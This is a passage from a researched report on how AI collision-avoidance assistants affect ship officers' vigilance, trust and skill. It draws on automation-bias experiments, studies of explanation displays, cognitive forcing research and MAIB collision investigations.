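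In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Neither group's checking fell significantly over the four half-hour blocks. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered, but the students went on checking almost everything. An officer who says they trust the assistant again may therefore still be checking it carefully.

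Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two kinds of failure, wrong advice and no advice, in another process-control simulation. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then without warning gave one group wrong advice and another group none. A control group never had an aid.

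While the aid was correct, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, with a lower workload. When it gave no advice, they became slower and somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

If the same holds on a bridge, an officer whose assistant freezes during an encounter will probably take longer to choose a manoeuvre, while one who gets a bad suggestion is more likely to choose the wrong manoeuvre. But the people in the experiment still had a fault to diagnose when the advice disappeared. An officer who gets no alert about an unlit boat may not know there is anything to deal with, so missing alerts could be more dangerous at sea than this experiment suggests. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians are most inclined to accept a machine's guidance when it calls a case normal, which is equivalent to a screen without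 an alert on a bridge.

The effect of wrong advice may also depend on how much of the task the machine does. Wickens (2021) argued in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* that more automation helps more when it is correct and hurts more when it fails. A 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, tested two kinds of aid with pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. Correct advice improved the pilots' decisions, but wrong advice made their decisions worse than having no aid. The difference was larger with an aid that recommended a response than with one that only identified where the ice was.

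The life-support experiment did not show this pattern. Six of the 14 students accepted the wrong diagnosis when the aid only diagnosed faults, seven when it also recommended actions, and five when it carried them out. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. An assistant that only ranks risks is probably somewhat less harmful when wrong than one that suggests a turn, but the evidence is mixed.

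### How far the laboratory resembles a watch

Like officers, the students had several tasks, an alarm and independent evidence to consult. But the students' readings unambiguously contradicted the wrong diagnosis. At sea, two competent officers may choose different manoeuvres for the same encounter, so a bad suggestion is harder to recognise.

The pace of the first experiment also differed from that of a night watch. The students dealt with six faults in 40 minutes, and an alarm announced each one, so they knew when to check. An officer alone at night may see no other ship for an hour, then need to notice one without any prompt.

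Researchers still disagree about how far such laboratory effects carry over to qualified professionals in realistic simulators. Officers should make fewer mistakes than students, because they have years of training and their own lives may depend on the answer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes some evidence from radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

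| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Part of the gap probably arose because correct suggestions helped, so the wrong ones may have done less harm than it appears from the table. The review also cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and made unusually many errors.

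The experiment differs most from work on a ship in its length. The students used their aid for a few hours, while officers may use an assistant for years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such a short experiment may underestimate how much skill people lose in real work.

### What a clean record proves

Like a short trial on one ship, an officer's experience may include too few encounters to show that failures are rare. After 300 correct recommendations in a row, the failure rate could still be about 1%, since an assistant with that rate would have about a 5% chance of such a run (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At ten encounters a day, that rate would mean a bad recommendation about every ten days.

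For *n* correct recommendations without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. It applies only to situations like those in the record. Suppose the officer divides the 300 cases by where they happened:

| Situation | Correct recommendations | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 250 | 1.2% |
| Coastal traffic lanes | 35 | 8% |
| Fishing grounds at night | 15 | 18% |
| Fog in a crowded strait | 0 | No limit |

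An officer who treats this as one record of 300 successes will expect too much of the assistant in the fishing grounds, where its errors may well be most common. Pharmer and colleagues made their aid less reliable in harder encounters, those with a smaller predicted CPA, because they thought a real aid could plausibly behave this way. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a similar danger in medicine, where a usually reliable model may give a confident but wrong answer about an unfamiliar kind of case, and a busy clinician may not question it.

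A record can also look clean because the officer didn't notice the assistant's failures. If the officer properly checked only 60 of the 300 recommendations, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5%. The less the officer checks, the weaker a clean record is as evidence that the assistant is reliable.

A company can learn far more than one officer. If 100 ships each have 300 properly checked recommendations without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate drops to about 0.01%, provided that the software and the mix of waters stay the same. But someone still has to check the recommendations. The officer's own record has the same limitations, so 300 safe encounters don't prove that an officer makes fewer than one serious mistake in 100.

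### Watchkeepers without an assistant

In three recent collisions, watchkeepers had radar, AIS and other modern aids, but apparently no AI assistant. Two of the collisions happened on the morning of 24 October 2023.

The cargo ship Scot Explorer hit the gas carrier Happy Falcon off Denmark at 10:43, in daylight and good visibility. MAIB's *Collision between general cargo vessel Scot Explorer and gas carrier Happy Falcon* (2024) is a preliminary assessment, not a full investigation. Happy Falcon had stopped with an engine fault at 10:18. Her crew displayed no signals that she was unable to manoeuvre and did not update her AIS status. Scot Explorer's master was alone on the bridge and busy with other duties as his ship approached at 12 knots.

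Both of Scot Explorer's radars showed Happy Falcon, but nobody had selected her for ARPA tracking. Both ECDIS units were on silent. When the ships were about 200 metres apart, a crew member who had been working on deck ran to the bridge to warn the master. Nobody was injured.

An assistant that tracked every target automatically would have had a good chance of preventing this collision. With the Swedish trial's limits of 0.5 miles and 24 minutes, it would have alerted the crew at about 10:19. But an alert works only if the crew leave the sound on, which they had not done with the ECDIS. A dedicated lookout on the bridge would probably also have seen the other ship in time.

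The other collision that morning happened before dawn in the German Bight, between the cargo ship Verity, heading north, and the bulk carrier Polesie, heading west. Verity sank, and five of her seven crew died. MAIB's *Collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity* (2026) introduces the final report of its investigation. The ships were clearly on crossing courses with plenty of room, and Verity was required to give way, according to World Ports' *Fatal German Bight Ship Collision Was ‘Wholly Avoidable,’ MAIB Says*.

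Crew Mirror's *MAIB Report Reveals Watchkeeping Failures Led to Verity Ship Collision* says that both ships detected each other early on radar and AIS. But Baird Maritime's *MAIB publishes report on deadly collision between two cargo ships* explains that investigators found both watchkeepers were willing to pass too close. Their avoiding action was late, hesitant and hard for the other ship to recognise.

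Advice from shore did not prevent the collision either. Shore staff monitoring the area's shipping contacted Verity when the ships were less than 1.3 miles apart, with eight minutes left and a predicted CPA below 0.1 miles. Wikipedia's *2023 Heligoland ship collision* quotes these figures from the final report, which also called a later instruction to Polesie counterproductive because the ships were already so close.

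An assistant could have given an alert much earlier than the shore staff did. But an officer content to pass close may dismiss the alert or set a very small CPA limit. A suggestion to make an early, obvious turn might have helped Verity's officer more, but only if the officer was willing to give the other ship more room. The case for an assistant is therefore weaker here than on Scot Explorer.

For the third collision, MAIB appears to have published only an interim report. On 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong hit the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate off the Humber Estuary at about 16 knots, and one of Solong's crew died. According to the interim report, as quoted in The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*, visibility varied between 0.25 and 2 miles and neither bridge had a dedicated lookout. At Solong's speed, a lookout would have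 had between one and seven and a half minutes to see the tanker and react, so the watchkeeper needed radar to avoid the tanker in good time.

Further details come from the criminal trial of Solong's master, not from MAIB. The Independent's *Russian captain jailed over deadly North Sea tanker crash* reports that he was alone on watch and that the tanker had been visible on radar for 36 minutes. He had switched off the alarm that checks whether the watchkeeper is alert. The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites "Complacency and Arrogance"* (2026) reports that the court heard he tried to turn only when the ships were a mile apart. He said he had pressed the wrong button and left the autopilot on. The jury convicted him of manslaughter.

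If he had not noticed the tanker, an alert 24 minutes ahead, when it was still 6.4 miles away, might well have saved a life. If he knew about the tanker and meant to turn late, he would have learned little from an alert. By the time the turn failed, he had less than four minutes left. He might also have switched off the assistant, as he had the watch alarm.

The useful alert is easy to find after a collision, but the same assistant would have given other alerts on those watches, particularly in the German Bight, and the officers might have become used to dismissing them. Researchers could replay the recorded traffic through an assistant and count these alerts. Like the earlier accident investigations, MAIB's findings can't show how often watchkeepers fail.

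An assistant could also encourage the distraction it is meant to guard against. In 2021, the cargo ship Scot Carrier collided with the barge Karin Høj in the Baltic, and the barge's two crew died. A personal tablet had distracted Scot Carrier's watchkeeper, according to gCaptain's *UK Issues Investigation Report on Fatal ‘Scot Carrier’ Collision in Baltic Sea*. An alert might have made that officer look up in time, but an officer who has an assistant may feel safer picking up the tablet in the first place.

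### When an assistant helps even if officers check less

Even counting the fault the aid misdiagnosed, the students with an aid in Manzey's experiment made fewer mistakes overall than those without one. They correctly diagnosed almost all of the 18 faults for which the advice was correct, and 57% of them got the last one right despite the wrong advice. That is about 98% of all 19 faults, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. If students always accepted wrong advice as often as they did that first time, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before they did worse than the unaided group. But this comparison treats all mistakes as equally serious, and at sea one wrong turn can outweigh many correct ones.

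Suppose an officer working alone misses a fraction *p* of dangerous ships, and the assistant misses a fraction *q*. After coming to rely on the assistant, the officer alone would miss a larger fraction, *p′*. If their misses are independent, both miss a dangerous ship with probability *q* × *p′*, so together they do better than the officer did alone before relying on it as long as *q* × *p′* is less than *p*.

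Suppose the officer originally misses 1 ship in 1,000 and the assistant misses 1 in 100. With the assistant, the officer could miss up to 1 ship in 10, 100 times as many as before, without making the watch less safe. So for merchant ships in good conditions, an assistant can be worth having even if officers become much less attentive.

The margin is far smaller for boats that the assistant often misses. If it misses half of all unlit wooden boats in heavy rain, the officer's own miss rate for them can only double before the watch is less safe than it was without the assistant. The margin is probably smaller still, because darkness and rain affect both the officer and the cameras, so their misses are unlikely to be independent. The formula also leaves out wrong suggestions, which can lead the officer to mishandle an encounter that they would have handled well alone.

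These calculations show that reduced checking alone doesn't prove that an assistant makes a ship less safe. The danger depends on how much less officers check in the situations the assistant handles poorly. Nobody has measured *p*, *q* and *p′* on working ships, so we can't use the calculations to determine whether assistants make ships safer.

### Losing the skill, or never learning it

An officer who has judged traffic for ten years might lose some of that skill after starting to use an AI assistant, and a cadet who has always had one might never develop it. There is little evidence on either problem.

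Manzey and colleagues tested for loss of skill by taking the aid away after the students had used it for two hours. The students diagnosed faults as accurately as before and somewhat faster, probably because checking the aid's diagnoses had kept them in practice. Most had also become much better at controlling the oxygen level by hand while waiting for a repair. Only the group whose aid had done this for them did not improve, and their average was slightly worse than at the start.

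An officer with an advisory tool still has to alter course or speed, so the skill of handling the ship should last. Skill in deciding what to do is more at risk, especially if the officer accepts suggestions without first making a plan. The evidence from ships is weaker than the evidence from this experiment. The Norwegian ferry navigators said they had lost skill but took no test, and the ECDIS investigators found that officers were losing their paper-chart skills but did not measure how quickly.

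The experiment can't show whether beginners would learn to diagnose faults with an aid, because every student had first learned to do it without one. Wrong suggestions misled the inexperienced radiologists most easily, but that doesn't show what they would have learned if they had trained with AI from the start. The Antwerp survey recorded seafarers' fears about junior officers but didn't measure how those officers performed. No published study appears to have followed cadets who learned with a collision-avoidance assistant and then tested them without it.

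Junior officers could learn faster with an assistant if they made their own plan before looking at its suggestion. Most encounters end safely whether the officer's plan was good or poor, so the outcome gives a junior little feedback. Comparing the plan with the suggestion gives the junior feedback every time, and the junior can ask the master about any difference. A junior who doesn't plan first may learn only how to accept suggestions.

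The effect on skill would depend largely on the quality of the suggestions. In the Swedish trial, the turns AIM suggested in crossing encounters were often too small for the other ship to notice. An experienced officer may recognise this and make a larger turn, but a junior officer who had seen hundreds of such suggestions might come to think of a small turn as normal. Even careful checking against the assistant would then reinforce the mistake.

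Bainbridge noticed that the operators of her day could take over from the machines partly because they had once done the work by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. Ships still have masters from the earlier generation, so a junior officer who doubts the assistant can call someone who learned to judge traffic without one. In fifteen or twenty years, many masters may have used assistants since they were cadets. If they never learned to manage without them, calling the master will be a weaker safeguard.

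## Do explanations help officers decide when to rely on the assistant?

Few experiments have tested whether explanations help people reject bad advice. In the most direct test on a collision-avoidance task, displaying the aid's confidence in its advice did not help. Designers hope that showing the reasons for each suggestion will help officers who no longer check every one to catch the bad ones, and navigators ask for reasons in interviews.

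### What a display can reveal

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transparency from explainability, following the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. A transparent system shows what it has detected and what it is doing, while an explainable one also shows the aims and decisions behind its actions.

The table applies this to the crossing encounter used to explain how assistants work, in which a ship 6 miles away on the starboard bow will pass about half a mile off.

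| What the display reveals | Example | Error an officer could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The tracked ships, and the sensors that detect each one | A boat in plain view is missing from the list |
| Risk assessment | CPA 0.52 miles in 17 minutes, ranked first | The software ranks a dangerous ship low |
| Rule applied | Rule 15, give way | The software applies the crossing rule in fog |
| Planned manoeuvre | Turn 30° to starboard, drawn on the chart | The turn leads towards a shoal |
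| Rejected alternatives | A turn to port would cross ahead | The software rejected a good option for a poor reason |
| Uncertainty | CPA probably between 0.2 and 0.8 miles | A precise figure comes from poor data |

If no sensor has detected a fishing boat, the assistant's stated reasons for a turn would be the same as if the boat were not there. Only an officer who has seen the boat by eye could catch the mistake, by noticing that the boat is missing from the list of inputs.

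Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, recommend displays that show risk intuitively and trace decisions back to the COLREGs. They reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships. Most research on explanations at sea concerns people who supervise such ships, where the planned manoeuvre usually goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing, whereas a ship with an advisory assistant holds her course unless the officer acts.

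### What would count as help

An explanation helps officers decide when to rely on the assistant only if it leads them to reject more bad advice as well as accept good advice. If they accept more advice of both kinds, the explanation has increased their reliance on the assistant without helping them judge its advice.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 90 good and 10 bad. Without explanations, an officer accepts 72 of the good ones and 5 of the bad. With explanations, the officer accepts 86 good ones and 8 bad. The officer now makes the right choice, accepting a good suggestion or rejecting a bad one, 88 times instead of 77, but also accepts three more bad suggestions.

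Accepting a bad suggestion can cause a collision, whereas rejecting a good one often does little harm because the officer can usually find another safe manoeuvre. In this example, the officer rejects 14 fewer good suggestions with explanations, so the explanations do more harm than good if accepting a bad suggestion is more than about five times as harmful as rejecting a good one. To find out whether an explanation helps or harms, researchers have to include bad advice in their tests and count how often people follow it.

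### Seven students and a suggested route

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, began by giving participants almost no explanation of the system's suggested routes. Seven final-year deck-officer students, each with at least two years at sea, saw a suggested route on an ECDIS in a full bridge simulator. They played shore-based operators in charge of eight ships and had to step in when prompted to verify a ship's plan. They then had at least a minute before the ship needed to manoeuvre. The autopilot followed the suggested route unless they intervened.

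The students thought an AI had chosen the routes, but an experienced navigator had drawn them. In four of the eight scenarios, the route was deliberately worse than the best available, though it would not have caused a collision. The experiment could therefore have shown whether students recognised when not to rely on the assistant, but Madsen and colleagues do not report how often the students departed from the poor routes.

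On a scale from 0 to 100%, the students rated the system's trustworthiness at 58% on average and their comfort in relying on it for critical decisions at 44%. Two of the seven said that none of its suggestions had been misleading. They may have missed the poor routes, or they may not have considered a safe but clumsy route misleading.

In one scenario, the students misread a route shown without an explanation. Two ships were approaching from starboard, and the students thought the system was suggesting a turn to port to pass ahead of both. The route actually passed astern of the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. They were right to doubt the route, which was one of the poor ones, but their reason was wrong. Five of the seven said that suggestions were much harder to understand when the system was dealing with more than one ship.

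All seven students asked for a way to run the situation forward and see the outcome, which AIM's "play ahead" display already offers. Four wanted to know which COLREGs the system had applied, and three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account. These requests are sensible, but they don't show that the students would have rejected more poor routes with this information. The students also started with little knowledge of the traffic. An officer who has watched it develop for an hour may need less explanation, but one who has just taken over the watch may need as much as the students did.

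### Adding layers of information

Koen van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), includes a larger experiment, with 34 navigators. He first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they need to avoid collisions. He then worked with five navigators in workshops to design the displays used in the experiment, which added the system's reasoning in layers.

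The experiment measured situation awareness: perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and how well they did the task, but not their mental workload. Jirak and colleagues interpret the results to mean that transparency may improve awareness, and that the gain may depend on how complex the traffic is and how much of the reasoning the display shows.

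The summary in the University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense* (2024), an announcement of the thesis, states that transparency makes it easier for operators to decide whether to intervene, but gives no figures. Better awareness should help with that decision, but it doesn't necessarily lead officers to reject more bad manoeuvres. An officer may know exactly which turn the system plans, and why, without realising that the other ship's AIS position is wrong.

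*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) tested similar layers on students and licensed navigators in a simulator. The participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. Madsen's 2024 talk, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, also named the system's projection as the most important layer. But in the simulator study, the layers did not improve every level of awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decisions. Passivity alone doesn't show that the layers did harm, because letting the system carry on is right when its plan is good. It would be a bad sign if participants were equally passive when the plan was poor.

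### "Why this turn and not that one?"

People who ask for an explanation often want to know why something happened instead of something else they had in mind. Jose and colleagues built a display that gives this kind of explanation, which they call contrastive.

The planner predicts where many combinations of course and speed would take the ship. It gives each combination penalties for collision risk, breaking the COLREGs, leaving the planned course or speed, and differing from its previous suggestion, then suggests the one with the lowest total. The software then compares this suggestion with staying on the original route, and with the lowest-penalty manoeuvre of another kind, such as a turn to port. For each comparison, it finds the penalty on which the suggestion has the largest advantage and puts the result into a short ready-made sentence.

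The table gives invented costs for the crossing encounter above, with only three of the planner's seven costs.

| Cost | Suggested: 30° to starboard | Keep course | 20° to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 10 | 60 | 5 |
| Breaking a rule | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Leaving the planned course | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 75 | 51 |

The suggestion's main advantage over keeping course is a lower collision risk, so the screen would show that the ship passes 1.04 miles clear instead of 0.52. Its only advantage over the port turn is compliance with the rules, so the screen would cite Rule 15.

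The port turn would pass further from the other ship, at 1.55 miles, because the officer's ship would cross well ahead of it. The written explanation leaves this out because it draws only on criteria on which the suggestion is better. The omission does no harm here, because an officer should not choose the port turn anyway. But an officer deciding whether to reject a suggestion needs to know its disadvantages, which this method never includes. Adding the criterion on which the alternative has the largest advantage would be simple, and would probably make bad suggestions easier to spot.

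Four experienced mariners, who held or had held management-level certificates, tested the display. Each watched videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept the suggested manoeuvre. The simulated ship was an 8-metre boat capable of 34 knots. Conditions were calm, and the software had the exact position of every other vessel.

All four officers accepted the assistant's suggestion in both single-ship encounters. In the third encounter, with two ships approaching head-on, three declined it. They wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that breaks one of the COLREGs. In the fourth encounter, one officer declined. The explanations did not make these officers accept every suggestion, but nobody did the task without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations made any difference. None of the suggestions was deliberately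 wrong, so declining one was not necessarily the better choice.

The participants mostly found the explanations useful for understanding the system but were less sure they had enough information to decide. One ignored the explanation in the first encounter because the track on the chart was clear enough. Another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved.

Jose and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase workload in simple encounters, but they had asked participants how explanations affected their ability to react quickly. The answers are opinions about speed rather than measurements of workload. Van de Merwe found no effect on workload among 34 navigators, though he used different displays. The claim that Jose and colleagues' study "demonstrated" that these explanations are effective is too strong, because the study had four participants and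 no comparison group. Jose and colleagues also warn that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

### Explaining a system that learned by trial and error

The planner in that study uses a list of separate cost terms that its designers wrote, so the software can look up the reasons for a choice. A system that learned to steer by trial and error has no such list. In *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024) built one whose structure makes some of its reasons visible.

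Yoshioka and Hashimoto trained their system in a simulator with up to six other ships. They rewarded it for heading towards a waypoint and penalised it when another ship entered an area around its own ship. The system has two neural networks. The "actor" sets the rudder angle, and the "critic" estimates how much future reward that angle will bring. An ordinary critic produces a single number for the whole situation. Theirs calculates one number for the waypoint and one for each other ship, then adds them up. The number for each ship therefore shows the critic's estimate of how dangerous that ship is.

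Yoshioka and Hashimoto also gave the actor an attention mechanism, which weights each ship by its influence on the steering. The weights always add up to 1, so a harmless ship astern gets a weight of 1 if it is the only ship left. To correct for this, they multiply each ship's weight by its danger and call the product "intention". For example, a crossing ship with a danger of 8 and a weight of 0.7 scores 5.6, while a harmless ship with a danger of 0.1 and a weight of 1 scores 0.1.

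A display could colour the ships by this score. An officer who saw a ship on a steady bearing coloured as "harmless" would have a good reason to reject the suggestion. The display could not show the rule behind a turn, because the rewards do not include the COLREGs.

The scores also may not reflect how the system chose its steering, because the danger values come from the critic, which helped train the actor but does not steer. Yoshioka and Hashimoto also tried another method, comparing the critic's estimate for the chosen rudder angle with its estimate for going straight. In one encounter, the two methods gave similar results at about 600 seconds but different ones between 200 and 500 seconds. During that period, an officer's explanation for the same steering would have depended on which method the maker had chosen.

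Yoshioka and Hashimoto write that seafarers distrust such systems because they can't see how the systems reach decisions, and that seafarers can understand theirs. They tested it only in numerical simulations, without seafarers, and leave expert evaluation to later work. They have shown that software can extract these scores quickly enough for live display. It is still unknown whether officers would trust the scores, and whether that trust would be justified.

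### When the advice is wrong

The second Caskade experiment by Pharmer and colleagues comes closest to testing whether trust is calibrated, because a quarter of the aid's recommendations to turn were wrong. The 56 participants were psychology students, and half of them also saw Caskade's confidence level for each recommendation.

| | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
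| Without confidence scores | 74.5% | 51.3% | 23 points |
| With confidence scores | 76.2% | 60.6% | 16 points |

The students who saw confidence scores accepted more wrong advice, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Based on the reported standard errors, the scores could plausibly do anything from reducing acceptance of wrong advice by 7 points to increasing it by 26 points. The scores are therefore unlikely to help much, at least for students.

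The confidence scores may be part of the reason. Caskade was right in all of the easy encounters but displayed a confidence of only 75 to 80%. In the hard ones it was right 58% of the time and displayed 65 to 69%. The scores therefore varied much less than its real reliability. Even the lowest score was well above 50%, so a student with no idea which way to turn would still do best to follow the advice. A low score can prompt people to look harder, but they need evidence of their own to know that the advice is wrong.

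Explaining the aid beforehand may work better. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told students that Caskade took the collision rules into account. These students accepted more of its correct turns than students in the 2020 study by Wickens and colleagues (72% compared with 66%) and fewer of its wrong ones (68% compared with 85%). But the two studies used different students, and the researchers had also changed the aid so that it did consider the rules. Either the explanation or the better advice could account for the difference. The "wrong" turns in this task were also not clearly dangerous.

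Research outside shipping is more encouraging but mixed. According to Pharmer and colleagues, a 2023 review by Sargent and colleagues combined earlier experiments and found that transparency improved accuracy and speed but also made people depend more on the automation.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people direct unmanned vehicles using software that recommended a first and a second choice of plan. The software was wrong in three missions out of eight because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. A collision-avoidance assistant has the same problem if it has no data on a steering fault. More transparency improved performance and raised trust without increasing workload or response time. Accepting every recommendation would have produced poor results, but the improvement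 could still have come partly from people accepting more of the good plans.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on plant automation. Operators benefited from seeing what the automation was doing to individual components, but the experiments found no such benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures. A suggested manoeuvre combines several judgements about ships and rules, so it may be closer to a procedure than to a single component.

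The Antwerp survey can't add to this evidence, because its imaginary assistant was always right.

### The cost in time and attention

Explanations take time to read. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews 17 articles and reports that transparency had mixed effects on workload. In one experiment, people looked at the display longer as it became more transparent, and in another, the extra text seems to have raised workload. In other experiments, workload stayed the same or fell.

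Reading an explanation causes little delay when an officer has only one other ship to deal with. If the two ships are closing at 21 knots and the officer reads for 20 seconds, they come about 0.12 miles closer, which hardly matters with 17 minutes left before they meet. In a busy strait, reading 20 seconds of text about each of six ships would take two minutes, during which ships closing at that speed come 0.7 miles closer. The officer would also spend those two minutes looking at a screen when there is most to see outside. At night, a bright screen makes it harder to see unlit boats afterwards.

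Too much information can also have an effect much like complacency. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied people's eye movements and responses as they worked with a software agent. They concluded that people who saw none of its reasoning were probably complacent, while those who saw the most were more likely overwhelmed and had trouble using the information in their decisions.

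Jose and colleagues suggest displaying explanations only when the user asks for them. This would keep the screen clear in simple traffic, but an officer who wrongly trusts a suggestion has no reason to ask for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues propose that the system estimate the operator's mental state and adjust what it explains and when. The measurements they discuss include brain activity, which seems impractical to record while an officer walks around a bridge all night.

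A simpler possibility is to compare the assistant's suggestion with the officer's own plan. Three of Jose's four participants wanted to choose the alternative themselves. If the officer entered a plan first, the software could explain only the differences and show nothing when the two plans agreed. The officer would have less to read, and would read it when one of the plans was more likely to be wrong. The display would have to include where the officer's plan was better, or officers would mostly learn to defer to the assistant. The comparison would also miss mistakes that both plans shared.

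## Which procedures keep the officer's own judgement in use?

An officer can compare the assistant's suggestion with their own plan only if they make the plan first. A company's procedures can require this, along with independent checks, calls to the master, practice without the assistant and drills in which the assistant fails. Nobody appears to have tested these measures on officers using an AI assistant, so the case for them rests on experiments with other people and on whether the likely benefit justifies the time they take.

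### Making a plan before looking

An officer who plans a response to an encounter before seeing the assistant's suggested turn will notice if the two differ, while one who sees the suggestion first may look only for reasons to accept it. Psychologists call measures such as requiring a plan first "cognitive forcing functions", because they make people think at the moment of decision. Doctors use others, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

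*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In the forcing designs, participants saw the advice only after choosing for themselves, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

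| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but people with no AI still did far better on the same questions. On the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, people followed wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing instead of 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so choosing first may work no better than a compulsory wait.

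Overall scores did not improve either. If forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it probably lowered scores when the AI was right. The table suggests a drop from about 72% to 67% correct on those questions, but this estimate is rough and there may have been no drop.

People handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, the dislike was mild. When asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system frequently, participants gave the forcing designs 3.62 and the ordinary ones 3.78, which was not a significant difference. People who enjoy demanding mental work (those with a high "need for cognition") showed the clearest dislike.

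Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helps people with a high need for cognition more. With forcing, these people followed wrong advice 57% of the time instead of 77%, while the others went from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But the evidence is thin. When the AI was wrong, the others improved almost as much at picking the right ingredient (from 9% to 26%, compared with 8% to 29% for people with a high need for cognition).

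Riva, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may be more willing to accept such friction. Officers already follow checklists, but they have also disconnected ECDIS alarms that annoyed them.

There seems to be no direct replication of the experiment, and related studies have mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites one on psychiatric decisions about violence risk (n = 373), in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. They relied less on wrong suggestions when they saw part of an explanation than when they saw none, but a full explanation worked better still. Hiding some of the assistant's reasons to make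 officers think is therefore probably a bad idea.

Making a judgement before seeing a tool's advice may not help people notice that the tool is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians used an AI whose reliability declined during the session. Half of them gave their own assessment before seeing its advice. Before the researchers asked directly about the decline, only three people in each half reported noticing it. The physicians who judged first also lost confidence in their unaided assessments, although those assessments did not get worse. An officer who keeps disagreeing with a faulty assistant might likewise start to doubt their own sound judgement.

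On ships, planning first also keeps officers in practice, though none of these experiments measured that benefit. Keeping officers in practice is a better reason to adopt the procedure than the modest evidence that it stops people following bad advice.

The procedure can't hide all of the assistant's assessment from the officer, who learns from an alert that the assistant has found a risk and may infer from silence that it hasn't. Alerts should still sound at once, because a late warning could lead to the loss of a ship, so the procedure can delay only the suggested manoeuvre.

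### Checking, giving a reason and calling the master

A visual bearing is a good check on the assistant because it doesn't depend on radar, AIS or the assistant's software. The officer should work out how much the bearing should change before reading the compass. For a ship 6 miles away and closing at 21 knots, the bearing changes by about 4 degrees in three minutes if the ship will pass 2 miles clear, by about 2 degrees if it will pass 1 mile clear, and not at all if it is on a collision course. An officer who expects 4 degrees and reads 1 can't easily mistake the result for confirmation of the assistant's prediction.

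*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) provides some evidence for thorough checking. Engineering students used a simulated life-support system and a diagnostic aid much like those in Manzey's later experiment. Students who later caught a wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. The careful students may simply have been better at the task. Checking also wasn't always enough, since a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

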